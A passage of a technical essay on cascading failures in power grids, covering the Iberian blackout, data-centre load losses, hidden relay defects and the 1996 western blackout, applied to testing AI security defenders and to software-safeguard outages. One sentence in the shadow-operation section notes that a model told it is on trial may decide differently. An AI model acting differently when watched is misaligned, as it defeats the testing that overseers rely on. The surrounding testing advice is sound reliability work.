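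Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt network between 380 and 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed up to 435. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service. Some plants could therefore lawfully disconnect as soon as the voltage passed the grid's legal limit, and the rest could do so once it was 5 kilovolts higher.

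Voltage depends largely on reactive power. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A transmission line produces a roughly constant amount and absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current, so a line at half its usual current absorbs only a quarter as much. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that lightly loaded lines therefore push the voltage up. Reactive power also travels poorly over long distances, so nearby equipment has to absorb the surplus.

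South-western Spain had little equipment that could do this quickly. Wind and solar plants supplied about 70 per cent of the country's generation that day, and most of them were in the south-west. They ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. Only ten conventional plants were adjusting to the voltage. Few of them were in the south-west, and several did not reliably absorb as much reactive power as the rules required. The operator also had reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, but its staff switched them by hand. At 12:32 about 42 per cent of the reactor capacity was disconnected.

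Between 12:03 and 12:22, power on the grid twice began to oscillate. Operators responded by reconnecting lines, cutting exports and switching off some shunt reactors. These measures damped the oscillations, but each one also raised the voltage. At 12:32 the voltage was still below 420 kilovolts, and the operators' calculations that morning had shown that the grid met the N-1 criterion.

### Three losses in 21 seconds

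Over the next 48 seconds, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. *The Iberian Blackout* calculates that, at a typical power factor, this removed about 100 megavars of reactive power absorption. Then whole plants began to disconnect. The times and amounts come from ENTSO-E's presentation of the panel's findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

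| Time | Place | Generation lost | Known reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Granada | 355 MW | Overvoltage relay on a transformer |
| 12:33:16 | Badajoz | 727 MW | Overvoltage trips at two substations |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Five provinces, including Seville and Huelva | 928 MW | Overvoltage for some plants, unknown for most |

The voltage on the main grid near Granada was 417.9 kilovolts just before the first trip, only 4.5 per cent above nominal. But the relay measured the voltage on the 220-kilovolt side of a transformer, whose fixed ratio made it higher relative to nominal, so an operator who monitored only the main grid would have had no warning. The relay tripped without delay at 242 kilovolts, which is 10 per cent above nominal but 3 kilovolts below the maximum that Bialek gives for normal operation of that network.

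When the Granada plants disconnected, they stopped absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. The lines that had carried their power now carried less current, so they absorbed less reactive power too. Both effects raised the voltage at neighbouring plants, whose relays then disconnected them, raising the voltage further for the remaining plants. The voltage on Spain's main grid stayed below the 435-kilovolt limit until 12:33:18, even though plants were already disconnecting because of overvoltage.

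Some owners had set their relays to trip at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Others had set no delay, so a brief peak was enough to trip them. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports at least ten trips that broke the requirements and says some relays measured voltage far from the plant's connection point. Many plants also connected to the grid through shared substations. According to EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, overvoltage relays disconnected these substations during the cascade, so one relay could take several plants offline.

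The loss of generation then lowered the frequency, which triggered automatic load shedding in Spain and Portugal. The scheme worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because its designers had planned for a shortage of generation and the underlying problem was high voltage. Disconnecting customers raised the voltage further, since many of them had been absorbing reactive power and the lines that served them now carried less current. Bialek adds that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout either. By 12:33:24 the peninsula had lost its last connection to France.

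### What the panel could not explain

The panel concluded that weak voltage control, the narrow margin, the relay settings, the hand-operated reactors and the earlier measures against oscillations all contributed, and that none was enough on its own.

In simulations in *The Iberian Blackout*, the same relays caused a collapse or tripped no plants, depending on their margins, their delays and how the plants responded to voltage. Its engineers adjusted a model grid with 26 wind and solar plants to resemble Spain's condition that day, then changed one thing at a time. In the main run, 16 plants tripped and the area separated from the rest of the system about four seconds after the first trip. When the plants adjusted their reactive power to the voltage, none tripped. When the most exposed plant started 3 per cent of nominal voltage below its trip setting instead of 1 per cent, only four tripped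 before the separation. When all the relays waited 50 milliseconds instead of a second, all 26 tripped. The model lost generation faster than Spain did, so its times are only a rough guide, but the difference between the runs supports the panel's conclusion.

The evidence on individual trips is thinner. The panel could not establish why 208 megawatts of smaller wind and solar plants disconnected in the first minute, or why most of the plants in the last group tripped. According to a passage quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), this was because the owners said they had no fault recordings. Many clocks were also too inaccurate to establish the order of events. The rising voltage and the overvoltage trips are well documented, so these gaps don't undermine the account of the cascade as a whole, but owners who don't know why their plants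 tripped can't tell which settings to change.

### Small generators in Britain

The generators that failed in Britain on 9 August 2019 were small ones on local networks. If a fault cuts a neighbourhood off from the main grid, a small generator there should stop, because it could keep wires live that repair crews believe are dead. Its relay cannot measure the break directly, so it infers one from a sudden shift in the timing of the voltage or a rapid change in frequency.

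That afternoon, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The fault shifted the voltage's timing over a wide area, and relays disconnected small generators even though their connection to the grid was intact. A large offshore wind farm and a gas plant also lost output. The frequency then fell fast enough to trip the relays of more small generators, which made the shortage worse. Automatic load shedding stopped the fall. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that more than a million customers lost power for nearly an hour.

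This relay setting makes sense for a single generator, because a false trip loses the owner a few minutes of output, while a missed trip could kill someone. But a large disturbance on an intact grid resembles a local break, and it reaches every small generator at about the same time.

### Data centres that count voltage dips

When data centres disconnect together, the grid loses demand instead of generation. Each one has an uninterruptible power supply, which switches the computers to batteries the moment the grid's voltage drops. The batteries last long enough to start a diesel generator. With the usual battery design, the computers return to grid power soon after the voltage recovers. Another design uses a flywheel and a diesel engine, and staff typically have to switch it back to grid power by hand.

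Some data centres also count voltage dips. After a set number within a set period, typically three in a minute, the site switches to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it. This is prudent for a single building, because repeated dips may come before a longer outage.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States. The line's breakers opened, then closed again automatically in case the fault had cleared, as it often does after lightning. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another dip. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* gives the exact times, from which the counter's reading follows:

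| Dip | Seconds after the first | Length in milliseconds | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | 2 |

At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of data centres disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts. The utility's relays had cleared every fault correctly and had disconnected none of these customers. All six dips together lasted about a third of a second. A counter set to five dips would never have disconnected the data centres, and neither would one set to three if the utility had spaced its attempts further apart. The utility and the data centres had each chosen their timing without regard to the other's.

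Operators handled the 2024 loss easily. The voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal, and they brought it down by switching off equipment that produces reactive power. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the surrounding region, reports a second loss of about 1,500 megawatts on 17 February 2025 and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. In 2026, a mechanical failure put a line in northern Virginia out of service, and 2,970 megawatts of data centres moved to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. This resembles the Spanish cascade, in which each disconnection also raised the voltage for the equipment that remained. The net loss was about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4 per cent of PJM's demand, but PJM reports no significant effect on reliability.

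Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services and writes in a personal capacity, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. Switching to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing, while losing power to its computers is very expensive, so designers set the equipment to switch readily. Companies then copied the same designs from site to site, which Savalia says caused the sites to trip together.

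### NERC's alert of May 2026

NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert dated 4 May, asks grid companies to take seven actions. It is only the third alert NERC has issued at this level, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the matter is urgent because these losses happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond.

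Several of the actions check the fleet as a whole. Grid companies should collect each data centre's protection settings, including the voltage and timing at which it would reconnect. They should study which faults could make many data centres disconnect at the same time, and repeat the review when a site grows or changes its use. Before a data centre starts operating, they should test it, where possible, with the voltage 10 per cent above and below normal while its computers are running. They should also install fault recorders, because many of the Spanish trips went unexplained without them.

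The alert required grid companies to report on their progress by 3 August 2026, but they face no penalty if they take none of the actions. The data centres are not yet subject to NERC's standards. In July, FERC ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for them by 31 December 2026, though PJM doesn't expect the requirements on staying connected until 2027. Texas has had such requirements in force since 1 August 2026.

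When planners in Texas doubt a data centre's settings, the state's grid operator tells them to assume that the site will disconnect if the voltage falls below 75 per cent of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it will not reconnect. If the owner can prove that the site withstands more than this, planners can use a more favourable assumption. The rule gives owners a reason to disclose their settings and stops planners from treating unknown sites as safe.

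### Who pays for staying connected

A ride-through rule specifies how far voltage or frequency may depart from normal, and for how long, before equipment may disconnect. For example, a rule might require a data centre to stay connected to the grid, or reconnect promptly, after any dip shorter than 100 milliseconds. All six dips in July 2024 were short enough for such a rule to apply.

Owners object that such rules put their equipment at risk for the benefit of everyone else. Savalia, who favours ride-through, accepts that the burden on owners is real. The disturbance reaches further into the building than current designs permit. Some equipment needs new software, some needs a redesign that takes years, and some installed equipment cannot comply at all. In its alert, NERC allows for this by asking for better ride-through only "up to equipment capability limitations".

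The objection is strongest for high voltage, which can damage insulation and electronics. Spain's rules let the operator run the grid up to the voltage at which some plants could disconnect, so any safety margin had to come from the owners' equipment. The panel recommended that Spain keep to the European limit of 420 kilovolts. That would leave 15 to 20 kilovolts between normal operation and disconnection, and the operator would share the burden with plant owners by controlling voltage more tightly.

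It is much weaker for the counters. Batteries already protect the computers during each dip, and most of the lost demand in 2024 came from sites that stayed off the grid after the voltage had recovered. A site could return automatically as long as its batteries held enough charge for another dip. It would need to return at a controlled pace, because thousands of megawatts returning at once would also disturb the grid.

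Owners also benefit from a grid that stays up, but one owner who changes a setting barely affects whether it does, so each can reasonably wait for the others to act. This is the main argument for a rule over voluntary guidance, and regulators have moved from guidance to rules before. In 2019 PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for wind and solar plants, and mandatory standards came later.

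### When one defender guards thousands of organisations

The maker of an AI defender may supply the same model, with the same default settings, to thousands of organisations. A faulty update can reach all of them within hours, as CrowdStrike's did in July 2024. Even without a faulty update, if the model misclassifies a harmless event on one network, it may do the same on every other network where that event occurs.

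Suppose a defender guards 5,000 organisations and wrongly isolates an important server at each of them once in 1,000 weeks, on average. If the mistakes are unrelated, about five organisations lose a server each week, and 20 or more lose one in fewer than one week in a million. If the mistakes all share one cause, nothing happens for years, and then all 5,000 organisations lose a server in the same week. The average is five a week in both cases, and no organisation could distinguish the two cases by reviewing its own incidents.

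The shared failure does more damage per server because organisations depend on one another. In the earlier example, a wrongful isolation cost $50,000 while a backup server was running, so isolating the main server was justified once the probability of attack reached 5 per cent. But the backup may belong to a hosting company that uses the same defender. If the same evidence leads the defender to isolate both servers, the mistake costs $1.9 million, and the threshold should have been 67 per cent. The customer's calculation was correct for one server but didn't account for what the same defender would do elsewhere.

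Isolating a machine can also make other networks appear to be under attack, much as each plant that tripped in Spain raised the voltage at the next one. If a defender isolates a payroll company's server, programs at hundreds of client companies will fail to log in, try again repeatedly and perhaps switch to an address they have never used. The defenders at those companies may find this suspicious. Some makers of defenders might also pool alerts from all their customers. The first few isolations would then make the same file look more dangerous everywhere else, even though every report came from the same model.

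### Replaying one signal across the fleet

A maker can measure this risk by replaying one ambiguous signal against every customer's settings and counting how many defenders would isolate a server at the same time. *The Iberian Blackout* presents an equivalent method for power grids. For each possible event, the method calculates the voltage at every plant's relay and lists the relays that would trip, then repeats the calculation with those trips as new events. It was tested on 74 events in one stressed state of a model grid. Full simulations showed that 33 of them would trip at least one more plant. The method flagged all 33, along with 11 that would not. It predicted too many trips in later rounds, so it is better at finding dangerous events than at estimating how far a cascade would go.

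A good test signal for a defender is legitimate, widespread and hard to distinguish from an attack. Suppose the developer of the migration tool in the running example releases a new version, and hundreds of companies run it on the same weekend. It renames files in bulk, and no defender has encountered the program before. The maker could test its fleet as follows:

1. Run the new version on a test server and record everything a defender would receive.
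2. Play the recording to a copy of each customer's defender, with that customer's actual settings and exemptions but without the power to isolate anything.
3. Note which copies would isolate a server, and after how many seconds. Count a customer whose settings are unknown as one that would lose its server, as planners in Texas do with data centres.
4. Find the largest number of isolations within any ten minutes, both in total and among organisations that share a supplier or provide the same public service.
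5. Add the failed logins and repeated requests that those isolations would cause, and replay the signal until no further defenders respond.

The maker should also test signals of different strengths. If all 5,000 customers keep the default threshold of 3,000 renamed files a minute, a tool that renames 2,900 will cause no isolations, and one that renames 3,100 may cause 5,000. A single test at the lower speed would make the fleet look safe. Varying the thresholds between customers would remove the sudden jump but leave some customers with a threshold that doesn't suit them.

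A limit on simultaneous isolations is probably a better remedy. With five unrelated mistakes a week across the fleet, three would fall within the same ten minutes by chance only about once in 300 years. A maker could therefore require a person to approve any further isolations after ten based on the same evidence within ten minutes. Unrelated mistakes would practically never reach that limit, but a shared false alarm or a real attack on many organisations would.

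In a real attack, a worm (malicious software that spreads by itself) would quickly reach the limit, and the defenders would then hold back just when many customers needed them. An attacker could also stage ten false alarms to weaken the defence everywhere else. So once the limit is reached, defenders should switch to a milder response, such as blocking the suspicious program or slowing its traffic, while the maker's staff examine the first ten cases. Some customers will still suffer damage that immediate isolation would have prevented, and they have the same objection as the data-centre owners. A maker should tell customers about the limit before they sign up, so that those who could not tolerate the delay can arrange other protection.

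A customer cannot run the replay because it can't see other customers' settings. It can ask the maker for the largest number of simultaneous isolations in the latest test, which signal caused them, and whether the maker repeats the test before each update. If the maker has never run the test, the customer cannot estimate well how much damage a wrongful isolation would do, because its suppliers and its backup may fail in the same minute.

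## Finding defects that show only under stress

Thresholds, votes and fleet-wide limits depend on each device working as its owner believes it does. Some relays contain a defect that has no effect for years and then causes a false trip during a nearby disturbance. Protection engineers call this a hidden failure. In the 1990s Arun Phadke, James Thorp, Stanley Horowitz and Surachet Tamronglak worked out how such defects arise and where they do damage.

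### A timer that sticks closed

Tamronglak defined a hidden failure as a permanent defect that makes a relay wrongly disconnect equipment as a direct result of another switching event. The defect may be a broken component, an unsuitable setting or a wiring error, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies*.

*Hidden Failures in Protection Systems* (Elizondo de la Garza, 2000) gives the example of a stuck timer. Suppose it is in the relay at West, on the 40-ohm line to Middle, where zone 3 is set to 100 ohms. In an older relay, zone 3 trips the line only when two contacts in series are both closed. The first closes when the ratio of voltage to current falls below 100 ohms. The second belongs to the timer and normally closes only if the ratio stays below 100 ohms for, say, one second, but in this example it has stuck closed.

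1. Under ordinary load the ratio is 200 ohms. The first contact is open, so nothing happens.
2. Lightning causes a fault on the next line, 30 ohms beyond Middle. The relay at West measures about 70 ohms, and its first contact closes.
3. In a sound relay, the timer would start, and the relay at Middle would clear the fault long before the second was up. In this one, both contacts are now closed, so the healthy line from West trips at once.

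Middle has lost two lines to one fault. If the zone 1 contact had stuck instead, the relay would have tripped the line immediately, on an ordinary day, and someone would have repaired the relay.

The region of vulnerability is the area where an event would activate the defect. Here it includes the nearest 60 ohms, or 86 per cent, of the 70-ohm line from Middle to East. Tamronglak's dissertation, *Analysis of power system disturbances due to relay hidden failures* (1994), found that the region's reach depends largely on the relay's settings. With a zone 3 setting of 70 ohms, the region would cover only 43 per cent of that line.

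A definition that covers both missed and unwanted trips is more useful than Tamronglak's, which leaves out missed trips. Elizondo de la Garza defends the omission by arguing that some other relay will eventually clear the fault. But his own list of cases includes a faulty contact in Quebec in 1988 that kept a load-shedding signal from reaching the computers that should have acted on it. The blackout that followed cut off 18,500 megawatts. The broader definition is particularly useful for an AI defender, which may have no backup.

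### Two defective relays on 2 July 1996

On 2 July 1996 a line from the Jim Bridger power plant in Wyoming sagged too close to a tree. About 34 seconds later the grid of western North America had split into five islands, and more than two million customers lost power. The region's coordinating council investigated, and Bonneville Power Administration (2023), a federal utility, released the council's report in answer to a freedom-of-information request. It gives this sequence:

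| Seconds after the fault | What happened | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | The Bridger–Kinport line tripped | Correct trip for the fault at the tree |
| 0.07 | The parallel Bridger–Goshen line tripped | False trip: failed timer |
| Soon after | Two of the plant's four generating units disconnected, removing 1,040 megawatts | Correct response to the loss of two lines |
| 1.8 | The Round Up–LaGrande line in Oregon tripped | False trip: corroded connection |
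| 23.9 | The Mill Creek–Antelope line from Montana to Idaho tripped | Zone 3 relay responded to heavy load |
| 27.2 to 28.1 | Four lines into the Boise area tripped | Voltage was collapsing |
| 29.6 to 29.7 | Three lines from Oregon to California tripped, interrupting more than 4,000 megawatts | Very low voltage |

The Bridger relay had nearly the same defect as the one at West. Its timer contact was always closed, so the relay needed only enough current to operate a second element, the fault detector, and the fault on the parallel line supplied that current.

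In the Round Up relay, the voltage opposes the pull of the current. Corrosion under a crimped connector had cut off part of the voltage, so one contact closed and stayed closed. The line remained in service until power flowing towards Idaho raised the current enough to operate the fault detector. Technicians had tested and calibrated the relay on 9 March, less than four months earlier. According to the council's report, routine maintenance would not detect such corrosion.

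Elizondo de la Garza counts the Mill Creek relay's trip as a hidden failure, even though nothing in the relay was broken, because nobody had studied its setting under such conditions. He classes the outdated setting behind the 1965 blackout the same way. Both fit the broader definition, but so would almost any setting that later proves wrong.

The defects explain only part of the breakup. The council named insufficient voltage support in the Northwest and Idaho as a primary factor, and concluded that losing the two Bridger lines should not have cut off any customers. The council had not finished its simulations when it reported, so it did not establish how much each false trip contributed.

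The next afternoon, the same line flashed over to the same tree. The same relay tripped the healthy line, and two generating units disconnected again. This time the flows through Idaho were lower, another generator was supporting the voltage near Boise, and operators disconnected some customers by hand. The disturbance stayed within one utility's system. How much damage the defective relay caused therefore depended heavily on the state of the grid, but too many conditions had changed to say which mattered most.

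Engineers had received recordings on 3 July that pointed to the Bridger relay, but they did not reach a conclusion in time to take it out of service. The line had redundant protection, so disabling the relay on suspicion would have done little harm.

### Where the 75 per cent figure comes from

Papers on protection often repeat that relays contribute to about 75 per cent of major disturbances. For example, *Hierarchically Coordinated Protection* (Tasdighi and Kezunovic, 2018) applies the figure to relay misoperation in North America and gives no period. The figure goes back at least to *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* (Phadke and Thorp, July 1996), where it is the share of significant disturbances reported by NERC from 1984 to 1988 in which relays were "involved in one way or another".

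That claim is weaker than the later one because it can include relays that were involved in a disturbance but correctly tripped a faulted line. *Cascading dynamics and mitigation assessment in power system disturbances* (Chen, Thorp and Dobson, 2005) puts the share at more than 70 per cent and adds that relays did not necessarily start the event. Barnes and colleagues instead cite 70 per cent as the share of double outages that relay misoperations cause.

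None of these figures measures the share of blackouts that hidden failures caused. NERC more recently counted misoperations in 57 per cent of transmission-related events in 2024. That figure is better evidence because its period and definition are clear, although the reporting criteria inflate it.

### Ranking relays by the damage they could do

A utility with thousands of relays needs to know which ones to inspect first. Thorp and Wang (2001), in *Computer Simulation of Cascading Disturbances in Electric Power Systems*, ranked the relays in a 3,000-node model of New York's grid. Each simulation starts with one line tripping. This exposes relays on neighbouring lines, each with a small chance of a false trip. If one trips, the program recalculates the flows and identifies which relays are exposed next.

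To find the probability of a whole sequence, the program multiplies the chance p for each exposed relay that tripped by 1 − p for each one that did not. Suppose three relays each have a 1 per cent chance of a false trip, and two of them trip. The probability of that sequence is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about one in 10,000. If it cuts off 1,000 megawatts, it adds 0.1 megawatts to the expected loss. A relay's vulnerability is the sum of these amounts over every blackout sequence that involves it, divided by the grid's total demand:

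vulnerability = sum of (probability × demand lost) / total demand

Thorp and Wang used 256 processors to simulate 41,053 blackouts of more than 10 megawatts. They identified the 25 most vulnerable relays and the 10 whose replacement would most improve reliability on a limited budget.

The ranking depends on probabilities they assumed, including a 50 per cent reduction for a new relay. Their model also calculates only the steady flows after each trip, so it leaves out power swings like those that split Chile's grid. Chen and colleagues used a simpler model that holds every voltage at its normal level, so it could not reproduce the voltage collapse in Idaho. Barnes and colleagues add that many network models omit the layout of breakers inside substations, which affects what a trip disconnects.

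More detailed simulations can also be wrong. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) used the region's standard model to simulate a second western blackout, five weeks after the first. The results did not match the recordings until the researchers made several changes to the model and its data.

These rankings are therefore better for choosing where to inspect than for predicting how often blackouts will happen. Finding defects also does not remove the need for spare capacity. When Chen and colleagues lowered the probability of hidden failures on every line, large blackouts became rarer but remained far more likely than they would be if outages were independent. Lighter loading or ample reserve generation changed that pattern.

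### Testing relays before and after they enter service

Before a relay enters service, technicians run commissioning tests. They feed it artificial voltages and currents and measure which values make it trip and how quickly. A simulated zone 3 fault would expose the stuck timer at West, because the relay would trip without waiting.

Two cases from Elizondo de la Garza show that such a test could still miss a defect. In Burbank, California, in 1992, someone had set two breaker-failure relays to wait 25 milliseconds instead of 167, which was too short for the ordinary relays to clear a fault. A timed test reveals this error only if the technician compares the result with the engineer's calculation rather than with the setting already in the relay. In 1995, a relay on another western line tripped falsely because nobody had turned on a communication channel that should have carried a blocking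 signal. To find that defect, technicians at both ends of the line need to simulate the same fault at the same moment.

Technicians should also test each condition for a trip separately. At Round Up, one contact had closed permanently, but anyone who checked only the relay's output would have found nothing wrong, because the fault detector had not operated.

Digital relays test themselves, but Barnes and colleagues note that these self-tests miss errors in the input and output circuits and cannot detect incorrect settings. Maintenance can find those errors but can also introduce new ones. Monitoring software needs testing too. WECC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* describes a control-room program that simulates equipment failures. Nobody had enabled the program's alarms, and incorrect parameters were masking its results.

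Engineers can also replay a recorded disturbance into a relay. The recording contains the distorted voltages and currents of a real event, which a simple artificial test lacks. Old recordings remain useful because disturbances recur. Hauer and Dagle (1999), in *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events*, found that the breakup of 2 July followed almost exactly the same path as an earlier one. But the relay cannot alter the recording, so replay does not show how the relay's trip would affect the rest of the grid.

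Technicians can also connect a new relay to a live line but leave its trip output disconnected. The relay logs every trip it would have caused, which can reveal reversed wiring or a setting too sensitive for the evening load. This trial cannot test the wiring to the breaker, and it shows little about how the relay responds to faults unless one occurs nearby. Before connecting the output, technicians must confirm that the relay is not already sending a trip signal.

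A correct setting can become wrong when the grid changes. On a test network, Tasdighi and Kezunovic found that losing a single pair of lines could affect the settings of 29 relays, some up to five connections away. A utility that rechecks only the relays next to a new or retired line would miss those farther away.

### Shadow operation and replay for an AI defender

An AI defender can have a defect much like the stuck timer. Suppose it isolates the application server only when files are being renamed in bulk and the change schedule shows no approved work. The password it uses to read the schedule expires, and the software treats the failed lookup as an empty schedule, so the second condition is now always true. Nothing happens for months because nobody renames files in bulk. Then the approved migration starts renaming them, and the defender isolates the server. The region of vulnerability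 is every server where approved work can resemble an attack.

Shadow operation is the equivalent of disconnecting a relay's trip output. The defender receives live data and makes its usual decisions, but other software records each isolation instead of carrying it out. Isolations should be blocked outside the AI model, because a model told that it is on trial may decide differently. Staff should record the result of each condition as well as the final decision. In the example, any approved change would then expose the expired password, even one that renames no files, because the log would show an empty schedule on a night when staff knew that work was planned.

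Shadow operation does not disconnect anyone, so it cannot show whether an isolation would set off further alarms or whether staff could reverse it. Testing for these problems still requires a deliberate isolation at a quiet hour.

Replay can supply the rare events that a shadow trial may not include. An organisation should replay its past attacks, to find out whether the defender misses them, along with legitimate events that could look like attacks:

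- moving files to a new system in bulk;
- restoring a server from backup;
- resetting every password after a breach;
- switching all traffic to a second data centre;
- losing one source of logs.

A hidden failure often needs two conditions at once, so tests should combine them. Twelve conditions make 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. An organisation might test every pair, then choose which groups of three to test by how much damage a wrongful isolation would do. It should also reserve some incidents for testing and not use them to adjust the defender. Private incidents are better for this, because a model's training data may include accounts of famous attacks.

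One replay of each event is not enough if the model's answers vary. A defender that wrongly isolates a server in 5 per cent of runs will pass a single test 95 per cent of the time. Testers need 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once.

The organisation should repeat these tests after any change to the model, its instructions, its data sources or the network. It can run a new version in shadow mode alongside the current one and have staff examine every case where they disagree. After a network change, the tests should also cover systems several dependencies away, because a change in a power grid can affect relay settings that far away.

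### What quiet months can show

A defender that has run for six months without a wrongful isolation may not have met the conditions that would cause one. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it has a defect that only a certain kind of crisis would expose, and that such a crisis occurs on average once every five years. The probability of no crisis in six months is e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent, whether or not the defect exists. Six quiet months therefore lower the estimated chance of a defect from 10 per cent to only 9.1 per cent. Two quiet years would lower it to 6.9 per cent.

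Ordinary days add many correct decisions to the defender's record but hardly test how it behaves in a crisis. The organisation should count how often each unusual condition has occurred and record what the defender did. After three migrations without a wrongful isolation, the error rate during migrations could still be as high as 63 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If staff have not restored a server from backup since the defender was installed, its live record contains no evidence of how it handles a restore, and they should replay one before they need to do it for real.

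## When software safeguards took down the services they guarded

Testing a defender's decisions will not reveal every way it can cause an outage. Since 2010, protective software has started or worsened several large computer failures. McAfee's antivirus program mistook a healthy Windows file for malware. Facebook's name servers made an outage worse by following a sensible rule. CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of computers without having classified anything as an attack, and Cloudflare had two comparable failures in late 2025. A more accurate detector would have helped only in the McAfee case.

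### McAfee, 2010: a healthy file mistaken for malware

Antivirus programs compare files with descriptions of known malware, which the maker updates almost daily. On the morning of 21 April 2010, McAfee released update 5958. Its description of the virus W32/Wecorl.a was so loose that it also matched svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs to run background services. According to US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a US government notice, the error affected computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3. McAfee's program quarantined the file, and the computers then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that customers had opened a thread on McAfee's support forum within an hour of the release.

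This was a false trip. The program worked as built, reached a wrong verdict and acted on it.

In *Follow-up*, Jason (2010) reports that a McAfee engineer explained the error to angry customers a month later. The engineer said a colleague had changed the company's test environment to match a government defence customer's computers and nobody had changed it back, so the tests missed the problem. On the grid, this would count as an as-left error. The explanation is second-hand, but it came from a McAfee representative.

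McAfee soon issued a corrected update and a tool that restored the missing file, but getting them onto the computers was harder. According to DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, the program that companies used to distribute updates had helped spread the faulty one but could not deliver the correction to machines without a network connection. Jason's organisation had thousands of affected computers, and he estimates that disruption at organisations in general lasted between a few hours and a few days.

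McAfee promised three rounds of testing before each release and automatic controls on changes to the test environment. It also planned a list of critical system files that its software should leave alone. Such a list would have prevented this outage, but it would also protect malware that infected a listed file.

The same kind of error still occurs. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that, after an update on 30 April 2026, Microsoft Defender classed some root certificates from the company DigiCert as malware. Computers use these certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust, and Defender removed them from some machines. In *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, Hanspal (2026) told customers that a further update should restore them automatically. Microsoft could send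 the repair this way because the machines could still receive updates.

### Facebook, 2021: a sensible rule at every site

A private network called the backbone links Facebook's data centres. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, staff ran a command to assess the backbone's capacity, but it disconnected all the data centres. Facebook (2021) explains that an auditing program should have stopped the command but had a bug. The company declined to give Communications of the ACM further details.

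A safeguard then added to the damage. Facebook's name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, are in smaller facilities around the world. Each facility announces a route that the rest of the internet uses to reach its servers. If the servers lose contact with the data centres, they withdraw the route. When only one facility has a bad connection, withdrawing its route sends users to a healthy one. On 4 October every facility lost contact at the same time, so they all withdrew their routes. The name servers were still running, but nobody could reach them.

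Each server worked as designed, as many relays do in a cascade. It had no information about whether the other facilities were withdrawing too.

The rule probably made little direct difference to users. With the backbone down, the smaller facilities could not have fetched anyone's messages even if the name servers had stayed reachable. The rule did more harm to the repair, because many of the tools engineers would have used to investigate also needed the name servers. The outage lasted almost six hours, according to ThousandEyes' *4 reasons facebook went down so badly last week*, and also affected WhatsApp and Instagram. Facebook did not estimate how much of that time the rule added.

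Facebook promised more testing and drills, including simulations of losing the backbone, but announced no change to the withdrawal rule. A few facilities could keep their routes however unhealthy they appear, so that a shared problem could never remove every route. An organisation could likewise set a minimum number of servers that its AI defender must leave connected.

### CrowdStrike, 2024: 21 inputs expected, 20 supplied

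CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches for attacks while running in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole computer. The company often sends it files of detection rules so that it can respond to new attacks without new program code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of rule that the company introduced in February 2024. The definition of that rule type listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20.

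For five months the mismatch did no harm. Every rule of this type had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the 21st position, so the program never read the missing input. The rules in the automated tests had the same wildcard. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value there. When the program tried to read the 21st input, it read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows. A checking program had approved the rule because it was also written for 21 inputs.

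The mismatch was a hidden failure, like the relay timer that stuck closed. But the program crashed while evaluating the rule, before it produced a result, so the crash was not a false alarm.

CrowdStrike had not released the rule in stages. Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024) puts the number of affected Windows machines at over 8.5 million. On 29 July, ten days after the outage, about 99 per cent of the usual number of machines were online. The company corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list. It also began testing every new rule in the program that would read it, releasing rules in stages, and letting customers choose when to receive them.

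### Cloudflare, 2025: a bad file and a faulty off switch

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. One of its filters is a machine-learning model that scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot, an automated program. The model depends on a file listing the traits it should consider, and Cloudflare replaces the file every few minutes.

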